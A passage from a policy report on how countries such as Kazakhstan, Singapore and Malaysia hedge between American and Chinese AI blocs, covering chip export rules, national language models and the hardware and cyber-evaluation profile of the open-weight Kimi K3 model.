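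Qatar has done better. It joined Pax Silica early in 2026 and obtained its agreement for up to 300,000 chips that November. Membership may have helped, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia had obtained their allowances before Pax Silica existed. The UAE has since offered Washington closer supervision through its AI company G42, which in February 2026 proposed a system that would continuously show where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 suggested the system as a model for other members.

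Membership has caused political problems in the Philippines, where Pax Silica plans an industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports large demonstrations against it. The Philippine government therefore has to defend a foreign-backed project at home before the country has seen much benefit.

### What WAICO's members sign and receive

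WAICO is an international organisation with a founding treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO is independent, follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026).

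The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November, 38 countries had signed.

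The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems from different suppliers work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. Kazakhstan published a draft of the agreement before signing. The draft limits cooperation to civilian purposes, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. The Kazakh AI ministry expected membership to help narrow the technological gap between countries and to have no negative legal or economic consequences.

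| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | A treaty that members must approve |
| Size | 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for the AI Opportunity Statement | 38 signatories by November 2026 |
| Main work | Supply chains, from minerals to models | Standards, governance and sharing know-how |
| Benefits on offer | Joint investment and access to American technology | A say in standards, training and easier Chinese export terms |
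| Position in late 2026 | Working groups agreed, little visible spending | Not yet fully operational |

WAICO is formally more binding than Pax Silica but seems to require less of its members. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) found no mention of data sharing, access to computing, government purchasing or controlled technology in Kazakhstan's official summary of the WAICO treaty. Pax Silica signatories have no legal duties, but they want technology that Washington controls, so they can expect Washington to ask about their investment screening and protection of chips. WAICO's members have so far gained a seat in an organisation that has barely begun work.

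China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says that China was the first founding member to approve it. At that point, the other signatories, including Kazakhstan, had signed the agreement but not ratified it.

### The draft letter of August 2026

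The State Department's draft letter was addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to a 14 August Reuters report summarised in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, not a "membership subscription", and urges governments to choose deliberately. Neither the draft nor the declaration names China.

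About ten of the 35 governments that received the letter had never signed the declaration they were told to honour. The declaration also doesn't ban signatories from joining other organisations. Washington was trying to add that condition after governments had joined, and because the declaration is non-binding, it could enforce the condition only by withholding something they wanted.

It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter. The draft had no date, Reuters could not learn when it would go out, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". No government appears to have published a reply, and Washington is not known to have excluded anyone.

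The State Department has since taken much the same position in public. In October it ruled out trusting any Pax Silica member that was "substantively engaging" in projects built around a rival idea of AI, according to Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report. The department has not said what counts as substantive. A government that signed the WAICO treaty but sent a junior diplomat to its meetings might pass, while one that adopted Chinese technical standards for its public services might not. Members have to guess, and Washington can decide case by case.

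WAICO gained at least eight signatories in the last two days of July and at most one between then and November. Washington's warning may have deterred some governments, but countries keen to be founders had probably signed already, and those with close ties to the United States had mostly stayed out from the start.

### Kazakhstan in both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington on 25 June. On 16 July he signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai, one day after public consultation on the draft closed in Kazakhstan. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's first session in Astana, according to Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026), and praised China's leadership in setting up the organization. Kazakhstan has long tried to keep good relations with Russia, China and the West at once, which its officials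 call a "multi-vector" foreign policy.

Kazakhstan wants to sell more than raw materials. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists mineral processing, data centres and parts for batteries and semiconductors as the industries the country hopes to build with American and other partners. Kazakhstan also wants a say in AI standards and help catching up technologically from WAICO.

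In return, Kazakhstan can offer minerals and electricity. The Times of Central Asia reports that it mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. It also processes beryllium, tantalum and niobium, and has plans for gallium and tungsten, which Washington wants to source from outside China. Its cheap electricity appeals to data-centre developers.

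Both sides have put money into Kazakhstan or promised to. Earlier in 2026 the government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build what it calls a data centre valley. Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a ceiling on future spending on one project and the second is one year's investment across the whole economy. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, $10 billion would pay for about a third of a gigawatt.

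Washington could do the most damage to the data centre valley. Its accelerators would be subject to American export rules, and the Commerce Department could refuse or delay them even after Kazakhstan had paid for the buildings and power supply. Huawei has too few chips to fill the gap. The Pax Silica declaration has no expulsion procedure, but Washington could leave Kazakhstan out of projects and working groups and stop inviting its officials to meetings.

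Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but this is weak evidence that Washington has begun to exclude it. Germany, the Netherlands, the EU and the other governments that joined in June did not sign either, nor did earlier members such as Norway and the Philippines.

Beijing has more influence over Kazakhstan's wider economy than over its AI computing. It could slow investment and the infrastructure projects that Xi Jinping and Tokayev discussed in July, or make trade across the two countries' border more difficult. It could also refuse to license China's strongest models for private use in Kazakhstan if the October draft becomes final, but it could not take back any Chinese model that Kazakh engineers had already downloaded.

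Belonging to both groupings therefore gives Kazakhstan two partners that offer different things. China could not replace American chips if Kazakhstan lost them, and American investors seem unlikely to make up for a serious loss of Chinese trade. Kazakhstan has hedged against losing everything at once, but it still depends on Washington for the accelerators its data centres need.

### Washington's case for choosing

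*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an unnamed US official's reasoning behind the draft letter. The official found it hard to see how a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to an initiative China designed to promote a competing vision.

This could be an argument about security. Pax Silica members may receive chips and technical information that Washington wants to keep from China, and a government that works closely with Chinese engineers might let some of it leak. But joining WAICO adds little to that risk. Leaks depend more on who runs a data centre, who its customers are and whether anyone inspects it. The November chip rule supports this view. It was meant to stop diversion, and it named Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, as well as Brazil and Indonesia, founding members of WAICO.

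Kazakhstan has export laws and an electronic system for tracking controlled goods. Inspectors could check how well these work at a particular data centre, and US officials would learn more from those checks than from whether Kazakhstan attends meetings in Shanghai.

Washington has a better argument if its concern is competition over standards. WAICO's members plan to harmonise technical standards, while signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement plan to export their technology together. A country that helped write rules favouring Chinese systems would be working against its partners' sales. Washington could reasonably object to that, but it does not make Kazakhstan's uranium or tungsten supplies any less secure.

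Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, seemed to accept this distinction in January 2026, before WAICO existed. Asked about countries with close ties to China, including Kazakhstan, he said that minerals and semiconductor manufacturing differed in sensitivity, and he favoured a "trust but verify" approach. On that basis, Washington could keep Kazakhstan in mineral projects while applying stricter conditions to its data centres, but the draft letter made no such distinction.

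### Beijing's case against choosing

China presents WAICO as open to every country. Xi told a conference that it answered the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same conference that every nation needed a seat at the table. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that China and the United States should stop guarding against each other and that AI "should not be owned by major countries".

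China's conduct fits this message so far. It accepted Kazakhstan as a founding member of WAICO three weeks after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, and it is not known to have asked any member to leave an American initiative. WAICO also includes countries such as Togo and Dominica, which have few of the resources Pax Silica seeks.

China loses little by accepting any country as a member at this stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court other countries because it is building a new coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. A government in China's position would probably accept any country that wanted to join, whatever its own principles. Membership could matter more later, because the easier export terms in the October draft would give Beijing a benefit it could withdraw from a member that displeased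 it.

### Bargaining power for "swing countries"

Chan argues that the competition gives power to "swing countries", uncommitted states that both sides want to win over. In theory, such a country can play one side's offer against the other's and get better terms than a loyal ally would. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, agrees that "everyone is hedging" and says Kazakhs do not want a binary choice. But she also thinks Kazakhstan is in a very precarious position.

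Kazakhstan's experience supports the argument only in part. It has lost nothing visible by joining both groupings, even after Washington publicly expressed its displeasure. But membership did not bring in the record Chinese investment, which came in 2025, before Kazakhstan had signed up to either body. The data centre deal may owe more to cheap power than to diplomacy. Kazakhstan has shown that a country with scarce resources can refuse to choose between the two sides for at least a few months without either cutting it off.

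Countries with less to sell would find that harder. Kazakhstan supplies more than a quarter of American reactor operators' uranium, which they would struggle to replace quickly. Washington therefore has a reason to be patient with Kazakhstan that it lacks with a small country that wants a few thousand chips. Although the UAE had capital and energy to offer, G42 gave up its Chinese hardware and investments before it received American chips in large numbers.

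A country's bargaining power may also shrink once it has made its purchases. Kazakhstan can still change its plans for the data centre valley, slow its approval of the WAICO treaty or give mineral contracts to whoever offers better terms. Once the valley is full of Nvidia accelerators and its customers have tuned their software to them, Washington could threaten a working industry by withholding replacements. Kazakhstan would do best to settle the conditions of supply before it builds, including what Washington means by "substantively engaging" with WAICO.

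## Singapore and Malaysia: mixing American and Chinese suppliers

Singapore belongs to only one of the two organisations that Kazakhstan joined as a hedge, the American Pax Silica, but its government funds language models built on Alibaba's Qwen. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project on Huawei chips, and the government disowned it within two days. Both countries depend on American accelerators, and in November 2026 the US government put both on its list of places where receiving them requires a licence.

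### Singapore's suppliers

| Layer | Supplier | Who could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers | Washington, through licences |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others | Washington, through the companies |
| Base models | Alibaba, Meta, Google and a Swiss project | Beijing or Washington, for future versions only |
| Regional language data and testing | AI Singapore, a national research programme | Neither |
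| Governance rules | Singapore's government | Neither |

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes Singapore as a hub for the region's data, with many submarine cables and large data centres run by the three American cloud companies. Singapore has not hedged with Chinese suppliers for this infrastructure, and it could hardly do so while Huawei has so few chips to export. The November rule also favours American operators over any Singaporean company that wants to own its accelerators.

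Singapore has more choice in software. Its main national language model is SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages In One Network. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, places it in a S$70 million programme and says it is meant to give developers a base suited to the region's languages and customs, not to compete with frontier models. Singapore also wrote its own Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has updated it since. Tran reports that industry groups have adopted it as a template.

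### How far SEA-LION moved to a Chinese base

In November 2025 several outlets reported that Singapore had replaced Meta's models with Alibaba's. According to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025), AI Singapore started from Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in 119 languages and dialects. The model was then trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, with technical support from Alibaba. AI Singapore contributed regional data and evaluated the result.

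AI Singapore added a Chinese base for its SEA-LION models without giving up the American ones. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that SEA-LION has versions built on four open models: the American Llama and Gemma, the Chinese Qwen and the Swiss Apertus. AI Singapore has also continued to build on Qwen. According to its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a later version uses the newer Qwen3.6-27B, and Singapore's National Research Foundation paid for it.

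AI Singapore and Alibaba Cloud publicly gave technical and commercial reasons for using Qwen, and neither presented it as a choice between China and the United States. Leslie Teo, who runs AI products at AI Singapore, said the collaboration would make AI more inclusive and more representative of Southeast Asia, according to Computer Weekly. Alibaba Cloud cites better accuracy across languages and a model small enough to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The model also ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages. But AI Singapore did the evaluation itself, and both organisations were promoting a joint product, so the ranking is only modest evidence that Qwen was the best choice.

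AI Singapore can switch to another base model fairly cheaply. Its 100 billion regional tokens are about 0.3% of what Alibaba used to train the current base, and for a model of a given size, training cost rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. AI Singapore can keep its data and tests and repeat the work on the new base, although applications tuned to the old version would need retesting. The small share also shows how much Singapore relies on a foreign company to do the expensive base training and give the result away.

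China's October draft export rules would probably not interrupt that supply. Qwen3-32B took about 7 × 10^24 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is 7% of the draft's compute threshold, and the model's size is less than 2% of the parameter threshold. A future Qwen model of this size would need a licence only if it ranked among the world's ten best or Alibaba had trained it on sensitive data.

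### Selective alignment, and South Korea's delay

Tran's study is about "technological swing states", countries with real technical capacity and no exclusive tie to the United States or China. Singapore is its example of "selective alignment", in which a country deals with several powers at once, limits each partnership to a particular task such as cybersecurity or digital trade, and connects regional bodies with global ones.

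Not even the company that built a large AI model can fully explain how it reaches its answers, so governments and businesses rely on certificates, audits and documented procedures to decide whether to trust it. Tran argues that a country with credible procedures gains influence, because American, Chinese and European organisations can all accept its checks without opening their models to one another.

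South Korea follows what Tran calls a strategy of "delay and hedging". It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix own chip factories there. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let the two companies keep supplying those factories without a licence for each shipment. This gave the companies time to decide where to make billions of dollars of new investments. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers.

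Tran attributes the difference between South Korea and Singapore to what each would have to move. A chip factory in China takes years and billions of dollars to replace, so South Korea puts off choosing between the US and China for as long as it can. Singapore's strengths are in data, standards and digital services, where partnerships are easier to enter and leave. SEA-LION supports this argument well, because AI Singapore could add a Chinese base model without dropping its American ones.

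But the study does not discuss SEA-LION. Its chapter on Singapore names three American cloud companies and no Chinese supplier, so it gives little direct evidence that Singapore mixes the two. The study relies on case studies and uses network theory to think about a country's position, not to measure it. Tran acknowledges that the three cases, which also include India, are selective, and does not assume that governments follow these strategies on purpose.

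The study therefore cannot show that selective alignment gives Singapore its influence, since Singapore is also rich, well governed and on a major trade route. A stronger test would be a dispute in which Washington or Beijing wanted something from Singapore and settled for less because it needed Singapore's certification, but the study describes none. The South Korean waivers are better evidence because they were a real concession with a date and a value. Tran also counts South Korea's first-tier place in the American diffusion rule as partial protection, but Washington soon abandoned that rule.

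### Malaysia's two days with Huawei

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched what she called the country's Strategic AI Infrastructure. She said Malaysia would be the first country to activate Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, according to *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. A local company, Skyvast, would run the cloud service, which would host a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Teo said the first installation had only eight Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms.

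The next day Teo's office said it had retracted her remarks about Huawei, but gave no reason. Bloomberg noted that the retraction came shortly after a comment by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) reports that on Wednesday the trade ministry described the project as a private venture between Skyvast and Huawei, outside any government agreement or national programme. *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* (Kamil, 2025) adds that nobody had sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. The two accounts of the chips are hard to reconcile unless Huawei lent the first eight or otherwise supplied them without a sale.

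The project was small compared with the Gulf agreements. If the 3,000 units were single Ascend 910C chips, they would have had about as much computing power as 2,250 of Nvidia's H100s. But the announcement came at a bad time. Six days earlier, Washington had issued guidance on the legal risks of using Ascend chips anywhere in the world, and Malaysia was negotiating with the US over a 24% tariff on its goods that Trump had announced in April. Sacks's comment may have been enough to prompt the retraction, but Malaysia would have had good reason to avoid a quarrel over a few thousand chips even without it.

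### Malaysia's controls on American chips

Malaysia soon gave Washington more help enforcing its chip rules. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry (MITI) began requiring a permit for anyone who exports American AI chips from Malaysia or ships them through the country, according to its *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The ministry used a "catch-all" clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which requires companies to give 30 days' notice before moving an unlisted item if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse it. The law is meant for goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025).

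Customs officers have enforced the rule at least twice. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, worth 52.9 million ringgit and declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second seizure in October, worth $12.2 million. These cases show that Malaysia was trying to stop smuggling, but also confirm that smugglers were using the country.

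The November chip rule threatened a much larger business. Days before Washington published it, bankers said about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would notify them all once Washington officially explained its requirements.

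On 1 December Johari told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they had no proper records of who bought the chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for the importers' names. Officials lack proper records because the Malaysian permit covers chips that leave or pass through the country, but not chips that arrive and stay, even if a Chinese company rents them.

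### The security clauses in the trade agreement

Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. In return for a tariff of 19% instead of 24%, Malaysia accepted commitments that reach well beyond trade with the United States. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) gives the text. These are the clauses that matter most for AI:

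| Article | Malaysia's commitment |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | Consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" |
| 5.1 | When Washington restricts a third country's goods or services for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, adopt an equivalent measure or agree a timetable |
| 5.2(1) | Align with all American unilateral export controls in force, and stop Malaysian companies from undermining them |
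| 5.2(2) | Cooperate to restrict dealings with companies on American blacklists |
| 5.2(3) | Explore a system for screening foreign investment for security risks |

None of these clauses names China, but Huawei has been on one of the blacklists since 2019. A company like Skyvast that bought Huawei's Ascend servers would therefore be making the kind of deal that Malaysia had promised to help restrict. The promise would be harder to apply to Chinese open-weight models, because a user can download one without dealing with its developer. The clause on export controls could be the most demanding, because Malaysia may have agreed to follow rules that Washington adopts later, depending on how "in force" is interpreted.

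Malaysia got much less in return on technology. Under the agreement, Washington "may" consider Malaysian cooperation when it administers its own export controls. The agreement does not guarantee any chips, and it leaves the United States free to impose new tariffs for security or "other similar reasons".

The agreement has never taken effect. It enters into force 60 days after both governments have completed their legal procedures and exchanged written notices, unless they choose another date. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for his "reciprocal" tariffs did not authorise them. In March Johari called the agreement null and void, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. It was still unratified in June.

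The agreement still matters in tariff negotiations. Malaysia has paid a 10% American tariff since July 2026, officially because of concerns about forced labour, and on 25 November Washington proposed adding up to 18% because of excess industrial production. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Washington is also considering a rate of up to 25% if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Johari, who had declared the agreement dead, now cites its 19% ceiling in Malaysia's defence. The security clauses do not legally bind Malaysia, but ignoring them could be expensive until Washington sets the final rate, which it expects to do in the first quarter of 2027.

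### Why Washington reacted to one choice and not the other

Whether the Chinese technology was a chip or a model probably mattered most. The US government treats Huawei's chips as a direct rival to Nvidia's and has legal tools to discourage their use. It has no comparable rule against adapting a Chinese model that anyone can download. Malaysia's project included both Huawei chips and a Chinese model, and Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei.

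Publicity mattered too, but mainly through how each government presented its choice. Alibaba advertised Singapore's use of Qwen, and news reports described it as a defeat for Meta. But the announcement came from a company and a research programme, and it was about the languages the model handled and its ability to run on laptops. In Malaysia, a deputy minister announced a national first that used Chinese technology from the chips to the model. Without that speech, eight chips in a private company's server room might have attracted no attention.

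Malaysia also had more to lose from a dispute then than it could gain from the project. It was negotiating over a US tariff on many of its exports, and its data-centre industry needed Nvidia's chips. Singapore depends on American technology at least as heavily, but Washington is not known to have threatened it over Qwen, so SEA-LION does not show how Singapore would respond to pressure.

Neither country's approach protected its supply of chips. The November rule treats both as diversion risks, despite Singapore's Pax Silica membership and Malaysia's permits and seizures. A government can lose access to hardware because of what others ship through its ports, even if it chooses its models carefully.

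### How long mixing can last

This kind of hedging works only while both powers tolerate it. Singapore did not negotiate a right to combine American clouds with Chinese models. Washington could make a future chip licence conditional on keeping Qwen out of a data centre, and Beijing could stop approving open model releases. South Korea's waivers show how little security a country has when its arrangement depends on officials who can change their minds.

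Defenders of mixing can reply that small technical choices give the United States and China less to object to than a treaty or a national chip project, which has a date, a name and a government to hold responsible. When AI Singapore downloads a base model, no minister signs anything and no goods cross a border. Officials in Washington would have to search for a violation and then explain why a language model for Southeast Asia threatens American security.

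The reply is persuasive for SEA-LION, but it weakens as use grows. If Singapore ran its tax office and hospitals on Qwen, the choice of base model would be a matter of national policy, whatever officials called it. Washington objects to Pax Silica members "substantively engaging" with rival projects, but it has not said whether a state-funded model with a Chinese base would count.

Singapore's better protection is that it could drop its Chinese model without losing much. If Washington objected to Qwen, AI Singapore could continue with Gemma, Llama or Apertus, losing some quality and some months of work. A country that had filled a data centre with Ascend chips would have to replace the machines, and would need American licences to do it.

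## Open-weight models on domestic machines: Kimi K3 as a fallback

AI Singapore can treat its Chinese base model as replaceable partly because the model is small enough to run on a laptop. A government that lost a frontier service such as Fable 5 would want a much stronger substitute. In July 2026 the obvious candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot began offering access to K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5. It published the weights on 27 July, so anyone can now download the model, but far fewer can run it.

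### What the holder of a copy keeps and loses

If Beijing ordered Moonshot to stop serving foreigners, a ministry could keep using a copy of K3 on its own servers. Moonshot could not alter or retire that copy, or read what officials typed into it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts this dependability among the benefits of open-weight models.

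While it lasts, renting gives a customer more than holding a copy does, because the developer fixes faults, adds safeguards and releases better versions. The holder of a copy has to do this work or go without. K3 contains no information about events after its training, and Moonshot may never publish a successor, which would probably need a licence under China's October draft.

Moonshot can also change its terms. Willison (2026) recalls in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, added only a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. Moonshot wrote a different licence for K3. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A ministry is unlikely to count as a large commercial user,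 but a national telecoms company might.

Outside engineers can take over some of the developer's work. LMSYS (2026), an open-source group that writes software for running models, reported on the day of the release that it had already trained K3 further. It adjusted a small set of added weights and left the rest unchanged. In 12 hours, K3's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. One narrow test is little evidence of whether the model improved in general, but the result shows that people outside Moonshot can adapt K3.

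They may have had a head start, since the deployment guide for vLLM, another program for running models, described K3 two days before the weights came out. A developer that wanted to hinder foreign users could withhold such early help without breaking any promise.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store weights locally and practise switching to them, because a download site can be shut down as easily as an API. K3 fits on one two-terabyte drive, but a ministry should also store the software needed to run it. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the ready-made package for the model works only with version 13 of Nvidia's CUDA, so the weights would be of little use to engineers who could not get matching drivers.

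### Memory, machines and cost

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each and 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. Willison says the published files total 1.56 terabytes. Most of the extra 0.16 terabytes probably comes from the 4-bit format, which stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. That raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1.49 terabytes in total.

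Hyperstack, a cloud company, explains that Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards, and that the model uses 8 bits for the intermediate results of each calculation. The 4-bit version is therefore not a degraded copy of a better model, and storing the weights at 8 bits would double the memory for little benefit.

K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. It divides much of its network into 896 parts and uses 16 of them, plus a shared part, for each piece of text. This saves a great deal of calculation but no memory, because the operator has to keep all the weights loaded in case the next piece of text needs different parts.

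| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips to hold 1.4 TB (4 bits) | Chips to hold the published 1.56 TB | Chips to hold 2.8 TB (8 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 18 | 20 | 35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 5 | 6 | 10 |

These are minimums, since the chips also need memory for the text K3 is processing, which can be up to a million tokens long. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so in practice K3 needs two servers of H200s or one of B300s. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends two servers for the H200 and also lists the B300, GB300 and MI355X as tested. The MI355X gives buyers a second supplier, AMD, but it is also under US jurisdiction.

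Moonshot nevertheless recommends 64 or more accelerators with very fast links between them, because a cluster that size runs the model more efficiently. Each of 64 chips needs to hold only about 14 of the 896 experts and can process many users' requests to those experts together. LMSYS got about 113 tokens a second for a single user, and about 423 after training a small helper model that guesses the next few words for K3 to check. In a larger arrangement, it reached 2,633 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, a 64-chip cluster would process nearly 170,000 tokens a second, enough for a few thousand people at once, though throughput would probably be lower with everyday traffic.

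Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-accelerator cluster at $3–5 billion in 2026, or $30,000–50,000 per chip. At that price, the eight-chip minimum would cost $240,000–400,000 and Moonshot's recommended 64 chips would cost $1.9–3.2 million. A ministry buying 64 chips would pay more per chip than a company buying 100,000. It would also need a second cluster at another site to keep the model available during a fire or power cut. Scaled down from the same source's electricity figures, 64 chips would draw 80–115 kilowatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply.

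Most governments could therefore obtain the hardware for a single fallback. The 35,000 chips that the US allows G42 would fill more than 500 clusters of this size. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for running a government's sensitive workloads domestically is much higher, at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, because it covers many more users and services.

A government that can afford the chips still needs American permission to buy them. If it waited to order them until it lost API access, it would be seeking that permission when a delay or refusal would do the most harm.

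### How far K3 trails closed models

Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* that the model's overall performance trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it consistently beat the other models the company tested. A developer's own comparison is weak evidence that the gap is small, though Moonshot's admission that K3 trails deserves some weight because it goes against the company's interest.

The most useful independent assessment covers cyber skills, which were also Washington's stated worry about Fable 5. AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights came out. It describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards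 a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open model | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Weaknesses turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
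| Average step reached on the network, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full takeovers of the network | 1 in 10 attempts | – | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

The 76% comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage of the assessment.

K3 clearly outperformed the earlier open model but was clearly weaker than the closed ones. The gap was widest on the hardest part of ExploitBench, gaining full control of a target, which K3 never did. K3's single complete takeover still matters because only closed models had managed one before.

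The testers call the results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot was hosting K3, so its overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would get less help from those models, so for a foreign defender the practical gap between them and K3 may be smaller than the scores suggest. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately given a way in, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on well-run systems.

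AISI has also measured the gap in months. It compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on the main network. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, were also cheaper to use. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

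By autumn the newest open model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had apparently overtaken K3. The House committees report that in September an American developer found the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. This finding should be treated with some caution because American laboratories compete with Zhipu. CAISI's parent agency supports the more modest conclusion that the model was the most cyber-capable open model so far.

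For general work, customers' choices give a rougher measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. The House committees, which are not sympathetic to Beijing, attribute the spread of Chinese models among American companies to price, ease of adaptation and "near-frontier performance". Price is clearly part of the reason, but companies would not use a cheap model that failed at the job.

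A lag of about five months would have been tolerable in June, when the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but it would be a bigger problem in a long dispute. A stored copy does not improve, so if open releases stopped as well, the gap would grow every time closed developers released a better model.

### The American debate over Chinese open models

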